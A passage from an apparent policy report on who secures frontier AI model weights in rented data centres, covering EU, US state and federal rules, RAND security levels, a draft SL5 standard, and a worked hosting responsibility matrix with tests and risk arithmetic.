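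The main security duty, as ASIS International quotes it, is "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and their physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. A developer that rents every machine must still make sure that somebody protects this infrastructure.

An appendix to the Code is more specific about unpublished weights. Developers should keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy, admit only necessary staff to the data centres, and have the sites inspected regularly for intruders and unauthorised devices. They may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. A developer on rented premises can do little of this alone, because it needs the host to report each copy, control entry and let inspectors in.

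The Code binds only the developers that sign it, so it does not require a host to agree to any of this, and developers have no equivalent of DORA's mandatory audit clause to cite. The EU's AI Office checks the developer. The Code's stated objectives, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, include enabling the Office to assess developers that rely on the Code.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models. All three concern models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as in the withdrawn export control on weights. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws apply to developers anywhere in the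 world if people in those states can use their models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework on ten topics. One is how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", in the words of Mayer Brown (2025). "Unreleased" most naturally describes weights that the developer has not published, so it should cover a model that the public uses through a paid service. A host's technician is an external party, so a developer's framework ought to cover that person. But the developer chooses its own practices, and it could address the topic either by describing vetted staff and locked cages or by writing only that it uses reputable cloud companies.

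The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, so that the government can respond to emerging threats. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied a complete set of weights from a host's building, the developer might have nothing to report under that heading until someone was harmed.

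New York's RAISE Act is the clearest about hosts because it explicitly excludes them. Companies that only "use, deploy, license, host, or build applications on top of" other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California, New York requires large developers to publish their cybersecurity practices. It also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to Davis Polk. A developer may not know about a break-in at a rented data centre until the host reports it, so the hosting contract needs its own deadline for the host to notify the developer, preferably within hours.

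A cloud company can also be a developer. Google has to publish a framework for the models it trains, but it is a host for another company's weights in the same building. New York's exclusion would apply to Google if hosting were all it did.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It is also the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or later in some cases, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

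The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, on its internal controls, and on any material deviations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, and send the redacted report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The developer may redact details for cybersecurity reasons.

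This could become the best public check on weight security, but much depends on how auditors treat rented machines. Suppose a developer's framework relies on its host to control physical access. An auditor could read the hosting contract and accept the host's SOC 2 report without checking further, or could ask for the visitor log, which the host might refuse to hand over. The public would probably not learn which the auditor did, since the passage on physical security is an obvious one to redact.

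### The White House accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is one page long and entirely voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee.

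None of the four layers mentions weights or hosts. The controls are for monitoring what models can do and ensuring that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. These controls address the model's behaviour, but someone can steal the weights without the model misbehaving. A company could also ask its auditor to examine weight security, but the signatories have not agreed on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

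In June 2026 the president ordered a separate, voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release, which may have more to do with where weights are kept. The government has not published the rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a reported 30-day review during which submitted models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of access and limits on the developer's employees. If that is accurate, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer, its host or the government runs those environments and keeps the logs.

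### RAND's five security levels

Whether security is adequate depends on the attacker. Most people in the field now use a scale from RAND (2024) that grades security by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop.

RAND's researchers sorted attackers into five categories by money, skill and infrastructure. They listed 38 ways to get at weights, in nine groups that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Experts from AI companies, government and the security industry rated how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5, generally assuming the target was an average technology company. The researchers generally placed a safeguard against an attack in the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly mount that attack. The last column below gives examples from RAND's benchmarks that a developer on rented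 machines could not carry out without its host.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Measures that need the host's help |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A cloud provider's ordinary data-centre security |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Guards, and a log of restricted visitor access |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Frequent sweeps for intruders; dedicated devices for weights |
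| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; no personal devices nearby |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

Eight of the 38 attacks were probably infeasible for the three weaker categories of attacker but feasible for the top two. A company that plans only for criminals could reasonably ignore these eight, which would leave it defenceless against a state that used them.

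RAND includes compliance with FedRAMP High among its many measures for SL4. A host with that certification has met one of those measures, which is not enough to reach SL4.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. The experts also disagreed about whether limiting the rate of outgoing data helps much and whether only a few dozen people should have access to weights. RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a host that advertises "SL3 security" is relying on its own interpretation of a research report.

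RAND also wrote for AI companies and left the roles of other parties to future work. Its SL2 benchmark includes guards at the data centre but doesn't specify who employs them. At SL3, the security of a developer's supply chain should be commensurate with the developer's own, a sensible principle that provides almost no detail for drafting a contract.

The principle matters because a developer's copies of the weights can have very different levels of protection. RAND lists less secure copies as a separate attack route. If a developer guards its main copy at SL4 and sends another to a host at SL2, a thief only needs to get past the host's security to steal the weights.

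A later RAND report applies the same approach to algorithmic insights, the research knowledge behind a model, and lists 44 attack routes. These insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread among many people and places.

### From levels to controls

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn the highest level, SL5, into controls. They lead a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The document is a draft, version 0.1, from March 2026, and nobody has to follow it.

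The draft is an overlay, meaning it takes controls from NIST's catalogue and adds values and guidance for a particular purpose. It is deliberately incomplete. The drafters started with measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and new chip features, because developers cannot add these quickly once they need them.

The design centres on a "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines within a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run there, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would slow a thief who had got past every other defence. Larger transfers have to be carried by hand on encrypted drives. The draft does not yet set the bandwidth limit, whereas the withdrawn US export conditions tied theirs to the time needed to extract a model.

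Several of these controls would change a host's daily work:

- **Entry.** Only people at the highest of five vetting levels may enter the protected area unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A technician who comes to replace a failed chip needs either that clearance or an escort who has it.
- **Subcontractors.** Security requirements in the main contract must also appear in subcontracts, with checks on suppliers further down the chain.
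- **Contracts.** The draft includes NIST's control SA-4, under which a purchase contract must cover the "allocation of responsibility" for security or identify the responsible parties.

SA-4 comes the closest in this section to requiring a responsibility matrix for weights. But the guidance the draft adds to it covers chips and shielded racks, and doesn't explain how a developer and a landlord should divide the work.

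It is also unsettled who would check the result. Under the draft, a company's chief security officer or a site security manager approves the building. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The problem is worse on rented premises, because a site manager who works for the host would be approving their employer's building. The drafters are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and how to isolate power, cooling and fire systems that several protected areas share.

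Better chips could reduce how much a developer has to trust its host. With confidential computing, a chip decrypts the weights only inside itself and blocks access from the rest of the server, so even an administrator who controls the server can't read them. RAND's experts strongly favoured the technology but thought it was not ready for production in mid-2024. The March 2026 draft still finds gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the server's main processor, and the makers of commercial chips do not claim that their chips stop physical attacks. A host's staff have physical access, so for now the developer depends on the host's guards and vetting.

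In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays of its catalogue of security controls for AI systems, including one for AI developers. These were proposals for discussion and added no duties for developers or hosts. A NIST overlay would have more influence than one from a private task force, since federal agencies and their contractors already use the catalogue. It would still need a division of labour, because NIST deliberately wrote its controls without naming who performs them.

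### What developers and hosts disclose

A developer's own safety policy can fill some of this gap because, under the state laws, developers are expected to follow the practices they publish. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, since replaced, covered the use of rented machines. For models that needed the third level of safeguards, Anthropic had to document how they would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. However, the public couldn't learn from the policy what the partner had agreed to do.

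The same version did not require the standard to stop sophisticated insiders. Readers could not be sure whether this exclusion covered a cloud company's administrators, who have some of the same opportunities as a developer's own engineers. Because a host's staff work inside the building but not for the developer, a policy that divides people into insiders and outsiders needs to specify which they are.

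Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework instead recommended security levels aligned with RAND's for particular dangerous capabilities. This gives outsiders a clearer target than "appropriate safeguards" would. Google also runs its own large data centres, so it can implement more of the physical measures without negotiating with the building's owner. A developer that rents its machines could name the same level but depend on other companies for half of the work.

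Hosting contracts would settle many of these questions, but the parties rarely publish their security terms, and they have not done so for OpenAI's site in Abilene. A frontier developer may well have negotiated stricter terms than a cloud company's standard ones, but outsiders cannot check.

Hosts are becoming more important. In the talk *Security*, on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres. That should remove some of the least secure copies and leave more of the protection to the hosts that run the data centres.

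When responsibilities are not public, outsiders have little evidence for judging who was at fault after a failure. In August 2026 Meta blamed an incident on a testing partner's misconfiguration in a public statement. To judge that explanation, an outsider would need to know which company had to configure the test environment and which had to check the configuration before the test began. The incident involved testing, not the theft of weights, but a developer and its host could have the same dispute over a stolen model. Each could name a control that it thought the other was performing.

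### The duties compared

In the table, "none directly" means that a host has a duty only if its contract with the developer creates one.

| Instrument | Party bound | Duty on the host | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | None directly; the developer must secure the infrastructure it uses | The EU's AI Office assesses the developer |
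| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the framework duty on large ones | None directly | Published framework; state enforcement |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers, with the framework duty on large ones | None; companies that only host fall outside the definition | Published framework; incident reports; attorney general |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers, with the framework and audit duties on large ones | None directly | Independent audit of the developer, from 2028 |
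| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | None | An auditor or evaluator that each company works with; board committee |
| RAND's security levels | Nobody | None; many measures need a host's cooperation | None built in |
| Draft SL5 standard | Nobody yet | Would reach hosts through contracts and subcontracts | Self-certification, which the drafters question |
| Developers' own policies | The developer | Whatever the hosting contract adds | Mostly the developer's own reports, and audits where a law requires them |

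## Drafting and testing a responsibility matrix for frontier weights

A developer drafting a hosting contract for its weights has little to copy from. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), developers and data-centre operators must either treat AI sites like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls. The matrix below shows how an improvised division of responsibilities might look. The companies and assignments are invented, but most of the wording could come from existing schemes.

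### The case

Suppose a developer is training a frontier model on 16,000 AI chips. A cloud company owns and runs the machines, which no other customer uses. The cloud company leases the building from a landlord, whose guards control the doors. The finished weights will take up about 2 terabytes. Every few hours the machines save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume after a fault.

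Hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). Technicians therefore regularly bring in new parts and take out broken ones, and a broken drive may hold part of a checkpoint.

Training is probably an easier case than serving. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, notes that training tends to run on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, while companies serve finished models from rented chips and shared data centres in many places. The developer would need a matrix for each of those places too.

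### A first draft

PCI DSS requires a provider to tell customers which security responsibilities belong to each party. No such rule covers frontier weights, so the developer and the cloud company have to write the responsibility matrix themselves. The matrix distinguishes the performer, who does the work, from the accountable party, who answers for it if the work isn't done.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a server and its chips. A management controller is a small computer on each server's main board that administrators use to restart the server, change its firmware and control how it starts, whatever the operating system is doing.

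In the table, "SL5 draft" means the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

| Control | Performer | Accountable | Proof | Remedy | Source of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building access | Landlord's guards escort anyone without the highest vetting | Cloud company | Visitor log and door records | Fee reduction | SL5 draft, PE-2(3) |
| Disk disposal | Cloud company shreds failed drives on site | Cloud company | Developer's witness matches serial numbers to its inventory | Fixed payment for each missing drive | NIST's MP-6 |
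| Firmware and management controllers | Shared | Cloud company | Record of firmware versions | Replacement of the server | SL5 draft, SI-7(10) |
| Host administrators | Cloud company has two people approve each login | Cloud company | Its own yearly review | Damages, up to a cap | SL5 draft, AC-3(2) |
| Tenant isolation | Cloud company | Cloud company | Outside penetration test every six months | No rent until a retest succeeds | PCI DSS, Appendix A1 |
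| Outbound traffic limits | Developer | Developer | Attempt to send out a dummy file | None | SL5 draft, SC-7(10) |
| Key custody | Developer keeps keys on its own premises | Developer | Key-use log, open to an auditor | None | Defense Department cloud guide |
| Developer staff access | Developer | Developer | Access list, open to an auditor | None | SL5 draft, AC-3(2) |
| Logs | Shared | Cloud company | Monthly sample | Fee reduction | AI Controls Matrix auditing guidance |
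| Staff vetting | Cloud company and landlord, each for its own staff | Cloud company | List of vetted people | Removal from the site | SL5 draft, PS-3 |
| Incident notice | Cloud company, within four hours of an incident | Cloud company | Yearly drill | Right to end the contract | NIST's IR-6 |
| Independent testing | Not named ("yearly testing will take place") | Not named | Test report | Retest | DORA's testing and audit clauses |

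The table looks complete, and the two companies might well sign it.

### Six tests

The tests below are a proposal based on how existing allocations go wrong. Each control *c* consists of one or more tasks. For a task *t*, let *p* be its performer and *a* the party accountable for it. A matrix passes if all six statements are true of every control and task.

1. Every control has a performer: *c* contains at least one task, and somebody is named to perform each task.
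2. Every shared control is split: each *t* has exactly one performer, *p*.
3. The performer has the power to act: if *N* is everything that *t* requires (access, equipment, information and legal permission) and *H* is everything that *p* has, then *N* ⊆ *H*.
4. Someone else can verify the work: there is a party *v*, with *v* ≠ *p*, that can examine evidence that *p* performed *t*.
5. Duties pass to subcontractors: every contract in the chain between the developer and *p* includes *t*.
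6. A breach has a consequence: there is a party *x*, with *x* ≠ *a*, that can make *a* bear a loss if *p* does not perform *t*.

If the parties recorded the matrix in OSCAL, a program could help with the first two tests. For the others, someone has to read the lease, look at the network and ask who would lose money.

### The rows that fail

Only disk disposal and tenant isolation pass.

| Row | Fault | Repair |
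|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Nobody has to hire a tester | Developer chooses and pays the tester; cloud company and landlord must admit it |
| Firmware and management controllers | "Shared" is not split | Manufacturers sign firmware; cloud company installs only signed versions; developer checks them before it releases any keys |
| Logs | "Shared" is not split | Cloud company records events and sends them out at once; developer reviews them daily and keeps a copy that the cloud company cannot erase |
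| Outbound traffic limits | Developer has no power to install equipment in the cloud company's network; no consequence | Developer sets the limit; cloud company installs the limiting hardware and accepts a penalty |
| Incident notice | Cloud company lacks information that the landlord may have | Landlord must report a forced door or missing equipment to both companies within an hour |
| Host administrators | Only the cloud company sees the evidence | Developer's employee watches each session and can stop it |
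| Building access | The lease says nothing about escorts | Cloud company adds the duty to the lease |
| Staff vetting | The lease says nothing about vetting guards | Cloud company adds the duty to the lease |
| Key custody; developer staff access | Developer would have to penalise itself | Outside auditor reports lapses to the developer's board and regulator |

The traffic limit also needs a precise scope. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 security experts, lists three ways to move weights out: the main network, the separate network that connects the management controllers, and covert channels. If the cloud company limited only the main network, it could truthfully report its task as done even though weights could still leave through the management network.

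The last row in the table shows a weakness in any matrix that a customer writes. The developer can cut the cloud company's fee for a missed duty, but faces no similar penalty when its own engineers share a password. California's and New York's laws help only a little, because they let the developer choose its own practices. An Illinois audit could create a consequence for the developer's failures from 2028, if the auditor examined these duties.

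Two rows remain doubtful after the repairs. Employers can vet their guards and technicians, but given the doubts that Thiergart and colleagues raise about private vetting, the landlord may be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service's recruit. Once the parties split the firmware row, one performer is the chip maker, which has no contract with the developer and may have promised the cloud company nothing about security beyond its standard terms of sale.

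### Complete coverage is not security

Suppose the parties fix everything they can and expand the matrix to 20 controls. Each control is necessary, meaning that a thief could take the weights if any one of them failed. Each has a 0.98 probability of holding for a year. If failures are independent, the probability that all of them hold is:

0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.67

There is about a one in three chance that at least one control fails during the year, even though the matrix passes every test. Each control would have to hold with a probability of about 0.997 to raise the probability that they all hold to 0.95.

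These numbers are illustrative, and there is little evidence to replace them with, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. A failed control leads to theft only if somebody finds the opening and uses it, though a capable attacker will be looking for it.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. An intruder who took over the management controllers might change the firmware, avoid the logs and bypass the limits on administrators. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that such a compromise can spread across a cluster. If each control still has a 0.98 chance of holding, dependence alone could put the combined probability anywhere between 0.60 and 0.98:

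- 0.98 if all 20 controls always fail together, for one shared reason;
- 0.60 if no two ever fail at the same time, because the twenty separate risks of 2% then add up to 40%.

A shared cause of failure therefore makes it more likely that every necessary control holds, but it also makes backups more likely to fail together. Suppose two encryption devices protect the same cable, and a thief must defeat both. If each fails with a probability of 0.02 and the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of 0.0004. If they fail together because they run the same faulty software, the probability is 0.02, fifty times higher. This is why Thiergart and colleagues require two devices from different suppliers on links between sites.

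The developer gains most from a backup that fails for different reasons from everything else. If it made one of the 20 controls perfect, the chance of some failure would fall only from 33% to 32%. Suppose instead that it added a hardware limit on outgoing data, which would stop a thief who had already got past another control. If that limit also held with a probability of 0.98, independently of the rest, the chance of losing the weights would be:

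0.33 × 0.02 ≈ 0.007

That is less than 1%, but the figure covers only theft over a network. The limit would not stop a technician from carrying the weights out on a drive. It also works only if the weights are much larger than the data that the developer legitimately needs to send out.

### What confidential computing moves

Several repaired rows still depend on the cloud company's administrators. Confidential computing would reduce that dependence. On current servers it works roughly as follows.

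1. The main processor starts a virtual machine whose memory the cloud company's software cannot read. The GPUs start in a matching protected mode.
2. The hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result. This is called attestation, and the signature can be traced to a key belonging to the manufacturer.
3. The developer compares the measurement with the software it approved. If they match, it sends the key to the weights.
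4. The weights become readable only inside the protected area. The hardware encrypts data that passes between the processor and the GPUs, or from one GPU to another.

The best recent measurements of the slowdown from confidential computing are in Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They ran the same work on one server with eight B200 chips, with the protection on and then off, and changed nothing else.

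| Work | Throughput lost or, for training, time added |
|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| The same on eight GPUs, with short answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Serving a smaller model on one GPU with unmodified software | 35–39% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs | 13% |
| The same with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

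The delay comes from encrypting commands and data as they move between chips; the calculations themselves are hardly slower. Better software removes most of the delay on a single GPU, but it cannot remove the delay from the constant exchange of results between GPUs that training requires. Research on the older H100 chip points to similar causes. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites research by Zhu and colleagues that identified transfers between processor and GPU as an important source of delay. Asad and Grunseid add that Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) traced the H100's slower commands to the same kind of secured channel.

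Asad and Grunseid are affiliated with Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low slowdown figures, though they report that Nvidia reached a similar result for serving. They measured speed and did not test whether the protection would stop an attacker.

With 13% overhead, a 100-day training run would take 113 days. The developer in the example should expect a larger slowdown, because its 16,000 chips would fill 2,000 such servers. Large clusters normally let network equipment read GPU memory directly, but the protected mode blocks this, so data moving between servers has to take a slower route through the main processors. The benchmark did not measure that delay. A newer standard for connecting devices could make the slower route unnecessary, but it was not yet available on the hardware that Asad and Grunseid used. For now, confidential computing suits a finished model on a few servers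 much better than it suits the cluster in the example.

If the developer did adopt it, the duties would change as follows. The assignments are inferences from how the technology works.

| Row | Cloud company | Developer | Chip makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host administrators | Still controls who can switch machines off or open them | Approves the software and checks each attestation | Build the barrier that keeps administrators out |
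| Firmware | Installs updates | Withholds keys from machines with the wrong version | Sign the firmware and guard the signing keys |
| Logs | Can see less of what the machines are doing | Monitors the work from inside the protected area | Disable some monitoring tools, which could leak data |
| Building access | Same duty as before | Same duty as before | Do not claim to stop physical attacks |

The developer would gain control over who can read the weights, but it would also have more work and new ways to fail. If it approved carelessly written code, the hardware would protect a program that leaked the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also describe a subtler attack, in which someone who controls the server runs approved operations in an unapproved order to extract data. Current chips don't prevent this.

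The chip makers would take on the most important duty, which is guarding the firmware signing keys. Anyone who stole a key could give the GPUs firmware that reported itself as genuine and turned the protection off. The developer can test a sample of chips before accepting them, as the SL5 draft requires, and confirm that they reject unsigned firmware, but it can't inspect how the manufacturer guards the key. It also has little power to demand better terms because only a few companies make this hardware, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes.

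*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that hardware that takes custody of weights has much greater potential, because it could greatly reduce the number of ways to attack them and might help countries verify each other's AI commitments. Using such hardware would make the manufacturer's row even more important, so any matrix that relies on attestation should name the chip makers and specify what happens if a signing key leaks.

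### Four designs for a wider rule

A developer acting alone may write a good matrix but fail to get its landlord to sign it. Regulators and industry bodies could help in at least four ways.

**Extending existing matrices** is the quickest option. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from a proven baseline, such as NIST's controls for high-impact systems, and recording where AI clusters need something different. Auditors already know these controls, many of which apply unchanged. The Cloud Security Alliance has already done part of this work in its AI matrix.

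The main objection is that commercial baselines were never meant to stop attacks by a state. RAND argued in 2024 that, if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would need much more investment than companies were on course to make. Supporters can fairly reply that drafters can make an extension as strict as they like, as the SL5 draft shows, but strict wording doesn't give a host a reason to pay for shielded rooms that no customer or law requires.

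**A dedicated standard for weights** could put in one document what general schemes spread across several. For example, NIST's draft on AI data centres covers the computing environment, while a related project covers the building, staff and supply chain. In the worked example, the landlord's guards and the cloud company's administrators would fall under different guidelines, and somebody would have to check that these were compatible. Writing a standard now would also give companies time to prepare measures that take a long time to put in place, such as the shielded buildings in the SL5 draft.

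Secrecy is a serious difficulty, although this is an inference and not a published criticism. A row precise enough to instruct a guard could also help an intruder, but if companies keep their rows secret, outsiders can't judge whether they are adequate. The published standard could list each control, the type of party that performs it and the required test, while companies give guard schedules and exact traffic limits only to a vetted assessor. This would work if the assessor were independent, which the SL5 draft does not yet require.

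**Licence or procurement conditions** would give a matrix legal force over hosts, which the state AI laws do not. BIS attempted this with export rules that it later withdrew. Section 1513 of the US defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 is another attempt. It directs the Defense Department to write a cyber and physical security framework for the AI it acquires, and to add that framework to its contracting rules and its certification programme for contractors, including those that only store or host AI (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC for AI?*, 2026). Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) says that procurement rules or contracts may also incorporate the final version of NIST's draft.

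But few companies can host a frontier cluster, and those that can have plenty of other customers. They might refuse the conditions, or charge so much for accepting them that the buyer drops them. Congress allowed for this, because the Department must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. However, if the conditions applied to every host, refusing them would bring no advantage. No single developer could achieve this by negotiating. That is a good argument for a licence that all large sites need. It is a weaker argument for procurement rules, because a cluster that trains a commercial model may have no government customer.

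**Making one party answerable for everything** would prevent disputes about whose job a control was. The EU already comes close to this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act as an explicit duty on developers of the most capable models to protect them from theft. The developer is the natural choice, since it knows what the weights are worth and decides where to send them. By contrast, Wiley Rein reads NIST's draft as treating security as shared among operators, users and model owners, but with measures that put more weight on operators.

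A developer that is held answerable might respond by collecting certificates, much as many of the agencies that GAO audited had relied on FedRAMP. After a theft, it could then show its regulator a set of clean reports. A regulator can discourage this by judging results. The EU's Code of Practice already expects independent testing and simulated attacks, so the regulator could ask whether testers managed to steal a dummy file and how long it took anyone to notice.

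Much of the harm from stolen weights could fall on people other than the developer, so its own losses may still not justify enough spending on security unless the law adds penalties. Being responsible for the landlord's guards also would not give the developer any power over them. The developer would still need the escort rule in the lease, and the landlord would need a reason to accept it.

For that reason, the strongest arrangement probably makes the developer responsible for the whole chain and uses licence conditions to bind the companies the developer cannot direct. An extension of NIST's catalogue could supply the matrix rows for both.
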